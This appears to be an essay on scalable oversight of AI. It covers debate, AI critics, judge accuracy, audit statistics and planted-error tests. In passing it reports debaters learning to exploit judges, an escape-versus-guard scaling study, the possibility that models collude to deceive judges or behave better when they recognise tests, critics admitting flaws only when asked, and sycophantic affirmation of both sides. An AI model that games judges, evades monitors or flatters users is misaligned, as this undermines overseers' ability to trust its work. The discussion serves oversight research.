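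Human judges face another difficulty when they know that an AI system is usually right. The two studies in *Confirmation bias* (2025) illustrate how hard it is to help such judges. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, and a careful judge catches 60% of its errors but wrongly rejects 8% of its correct answers. The judge's verdicts are right 88.8% of the time, slightly less than the 90% for someone who accepts every answer without checking. A company that scores its reviewers on overall accuracy would therefore rate the careful judge lower, even though catching most of the errors may matter far more than the average.

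### AI systems as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like to use weaker AI models to judge stronger ones. Elasky and colleagues tested a simplified debate in which a strong model proposes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model gives the verdict. The tasks were programming problems and abstract grid puzzles with known answers. For three of the five pairs of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher at telling right answers from wrong ones than it did with consultancy. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers, which lowered their false positive rate by 7 to 10 points. The judges in the experiment by Wen and colleagues needed this kind of improvement.

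For the other two pairs, debate had no effect. The critics there were no better than the judges at recognising wrong answers, and the judges summarised the critics' objections instead of checking them. The judges also checked the proposed solution much less often once there was a critic. This explanation is a reasonable hypothesis, but it rests on only five pairs. It suggests that a company could test in advance, on tasks with known answers, whether the critic recognises wrong answers better than the judge and whether the judge checks what the critic says.

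Carro and colleagues found that the same debates affected AI judges very differently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. If debate leaves a weak judge no better than random guessing, it has removed the little supervision that judge provided.

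Elasky and colleagues found that one independent critique gave almost the whole benefit and rebuttals added little, but they did not train their models on the verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* did, and found that extra rounds helped when the judge was weak. Training with a deliberately weakened judge that saw an answer, a critique and a reply produced nearly as much improvement as training with a normal judge that saw only the answer and the critique. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which training through debate made a model better at mathematics but taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

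To predict what happens as the gap between judge and debater grows, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, borrowed the Elo rating from chess. They had models of different abilities play four games, each with a "Guard" that tries to keep control and a "Houdini" that tries to escape it. The chance that the Guard wins is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) / 400))

where E_G and E_H are the two players' ratings at that game. The team then estimated how these ratings change with general ability, for which they used scores from Chatbot Arena. On that website a lead of 400 points means that users prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

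They also considered oversight in stages, where a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Across a total gap of 400 points, they estimated a 51.7% chance of success for debate, 13.5% for the deception game Mafia, 10.0% for finding backdoors in code and 9.4% for a wargame about an AI system trying to escape. The chances were lower for stronger systems. Debate did best partly because its judge improved with general ability while the debaters' success stayed flat. But 51.7% is not much protection, since a judge who guesses between two sides is right half the time.

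The estimates depend on debaters really opposing each other, though advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. Engels and colleagues also acknowledge that Chatbot Arena scores may partly reflect what people like. Their measure of capability therefore has some of the weaknesses of approval, which may matter most for systems trained on approval.

### Critics that find errors and invent them

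An AI critic alone costs less than a debate, and people have tried it for longer. Leike reported that human reviewers found 50% more flaws in summaries when a model gave them critiques, although the model wasn't superhuman and the task wasn't hard. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. It caught more bugs than the company's paid code reviewers, and it found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked "flawless".

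The critic also invented bugs. People working with it invented fewer than it did alone, but someone had to examine each report. Suppose 50 of 1,000 programs are faulty, and a critic flags 80% of the faulty ones and 10% of the good ones. It will raise 40 true alarms and 95 false ones. This helps a reviewer who can judge each alarm, because they have 135 programs to look at instead of 1,000, but a reviewer who can't will either ignore the critic or start rejecting good work.

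Elasky and colleagues note from earlier research that stronger models also produce work that is harder to criticise, so a stronger critic may not solve this. Leike was encouraged that the gap between the flaws a model could recognise and the flaws it would point out was small, but worried that the gap did not shrink as models grew. Greenblatt's agents in 2026 seemed to have such a gap, since they often admitted a problem only when he asked about it.

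If the critic comes from the same model as the author, it may share the author's mistaken beliefs. Suppose an author makes 100 errors, 40 of which come from a belief that the critic shares. The critic catches 80% of the other 60 and none of the 40, so 52 errors get through. A company that had measured the 80% catch rate on a different author's errors would expect 20 to get through.

Using a critic from another company helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

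Some variety among AI judges is still better than none. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority switched answers 16.5% of the time when they were right and only 8.6% of the time when they were wrong. In panels of different models, judges in the minority switched 11.1% of the time when they were right and 27.8% of the time when they were wrong. Discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% but didn't help the panels of copies.

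### What a clean audit shows

Debates and critics improve judgements about individual outputs. A company also needs to know how often its judges are wrong, which approval can't measure. The most direct way to measure it is to have experts recheck a random sample of accepted work in depth, as in the earlier invented example. The sample has to be random, because a company that rechecks only the work users complain about will study the errors people can already see.

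The result depends heavily on how good the auditor is. Write q for the share of outputs that are flawed, s for the share of flaws that the auditor finds, and n for the number of outputs in the sample. Then

chance of finding at least one flaw = 1 − (1 − q·s)ⁿ

Suppose 5% of outputs are flawed and the auditor examines 100. An auditor who recognizes 80% of the flaws has a 98% chance of finding at least one, while an auditor who recognizes only 2% will find none in about nine audits out of ten.

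| Share of flaws the auditor finds | Chance of finding any in 100 outputs | Outputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98% | 74 |
| 40% | 87% | 149 |
| 10% | 39% | 598 |
| 2% | 10% | 2,995 |

Suppose a manager thinks it equally likely that the work is flawless and that 5% of it is flawed. A clean audit by the best auditor in the table should lower the manager's estimate of the chance that the work is flawed from 50% to 1.7%. A clean audit by the worst should lower it only to 47.5%, even though both reports would read "100 outputs examined, no problems found".

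### Measuring the auditor

A company can estimate s with planted errors, as in the earlier example of pull requests. Leike proposed a similar method, targeted perturbations, in 2022. Researchers make some answers worse and measure how well people tell the versions apart, with and without AI assistance. They can then compare forms of assistance without knowing the right answer to a hard question, because they know what they changed.

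Tests with planted errors will usually overestimate the auditor's ability, because people plant errors they can think of, while training on approval leaves behind errors that reviewers overlook. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, measuring the programming judges on the starting model's mistakes would have overestimated how well they caught the trained model's. A company would do better to plant errors that reviewers once accepted and that later events exposed, and to collect new ones for each model.

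Two auditors who work separately can estimate how many flaws remain without any planted errors. Suppose the first finds eight flaws, the second finds six, and four of these are the same. The second auditor found half of the flaws that the first one found, so a reasonable guess is that the second found half of all the flaws, which would make 12 in total. Together they have found ten, so about two remain. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The method assumes that the auditors don't tend to overlook the same flaws. Two copies of one AI model might find the same eight flaws, and the estimate would then be that none remained, even if both had missed others.

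### Later outcomes, known answers and contradictions

If events will eventually settle a question, a company can record the AI system's answer and score it later. This suits forecasts, diagnoses and repairs better than merger advice. Developers can also simulate some outcomes instead of waiting for them. In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues show raters a simulation of what happened after someone took the AI system's advice, and only then ask for a rating. Someone who buys a product on false advice may like the conversation but be unhappy with the product when the simulation shows its delivery. The method depends on simulating the consequences correctly, so it would be least reliable on questions where nobody can foresee them.

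Auditors can check answers immediately if they ask questions whose answers are already known. The impossible coding tasks described earlier are a clever version of this. A model may recognise such a test and behave better than usual, so these tests work best when they look like ordinary requests.

A company can sometimes find errors without knowing the right answer. Nadia and her sister could each describe their quarrel to the same AI system and ask whether they were in the wrong. If it tells both women that they were right, at least one of them has had bad advice, though neither would have given the reply a thumbs-down. *ELEPHANT* (2025), an earlier study by Cheng and colleagues, found that models affirmed both sides of a moral conflict in 48% of cases.

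### Which developers publish such figures

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish results from tests with known answers, such as the figures for impossible coding tasks that Bowkis and colleagues collected. For GPT-5's 2025 system card, OpenAI also had an AI grader with web access check the model's replies to typical ChatGPT prompts for factual errors. Human fact-checkers agreed with the grader on 75% of claims, and when staff looked into the disagreements, they often found that the grader was right. This measure doesn't depend on whether the user was pleased, and it can cover far more replies than experts could. But it only works for claims that a web search can settle, which leaves out most advice and research judgement.

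These figures describe the models. Figures for the people who approve the models' work are rarer. The nearest example from a developer is the study by McAleese and colleagues, which compared paid reviewers with an AI critic on code that contained planted bugs. METR measured how often reviewers reject good work by testing maintainers on patches that their projects had already merged. To interpret a clean audit of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, a customer would need to know the share of flawed work that the auditors accept, measured on that model's mistakes.
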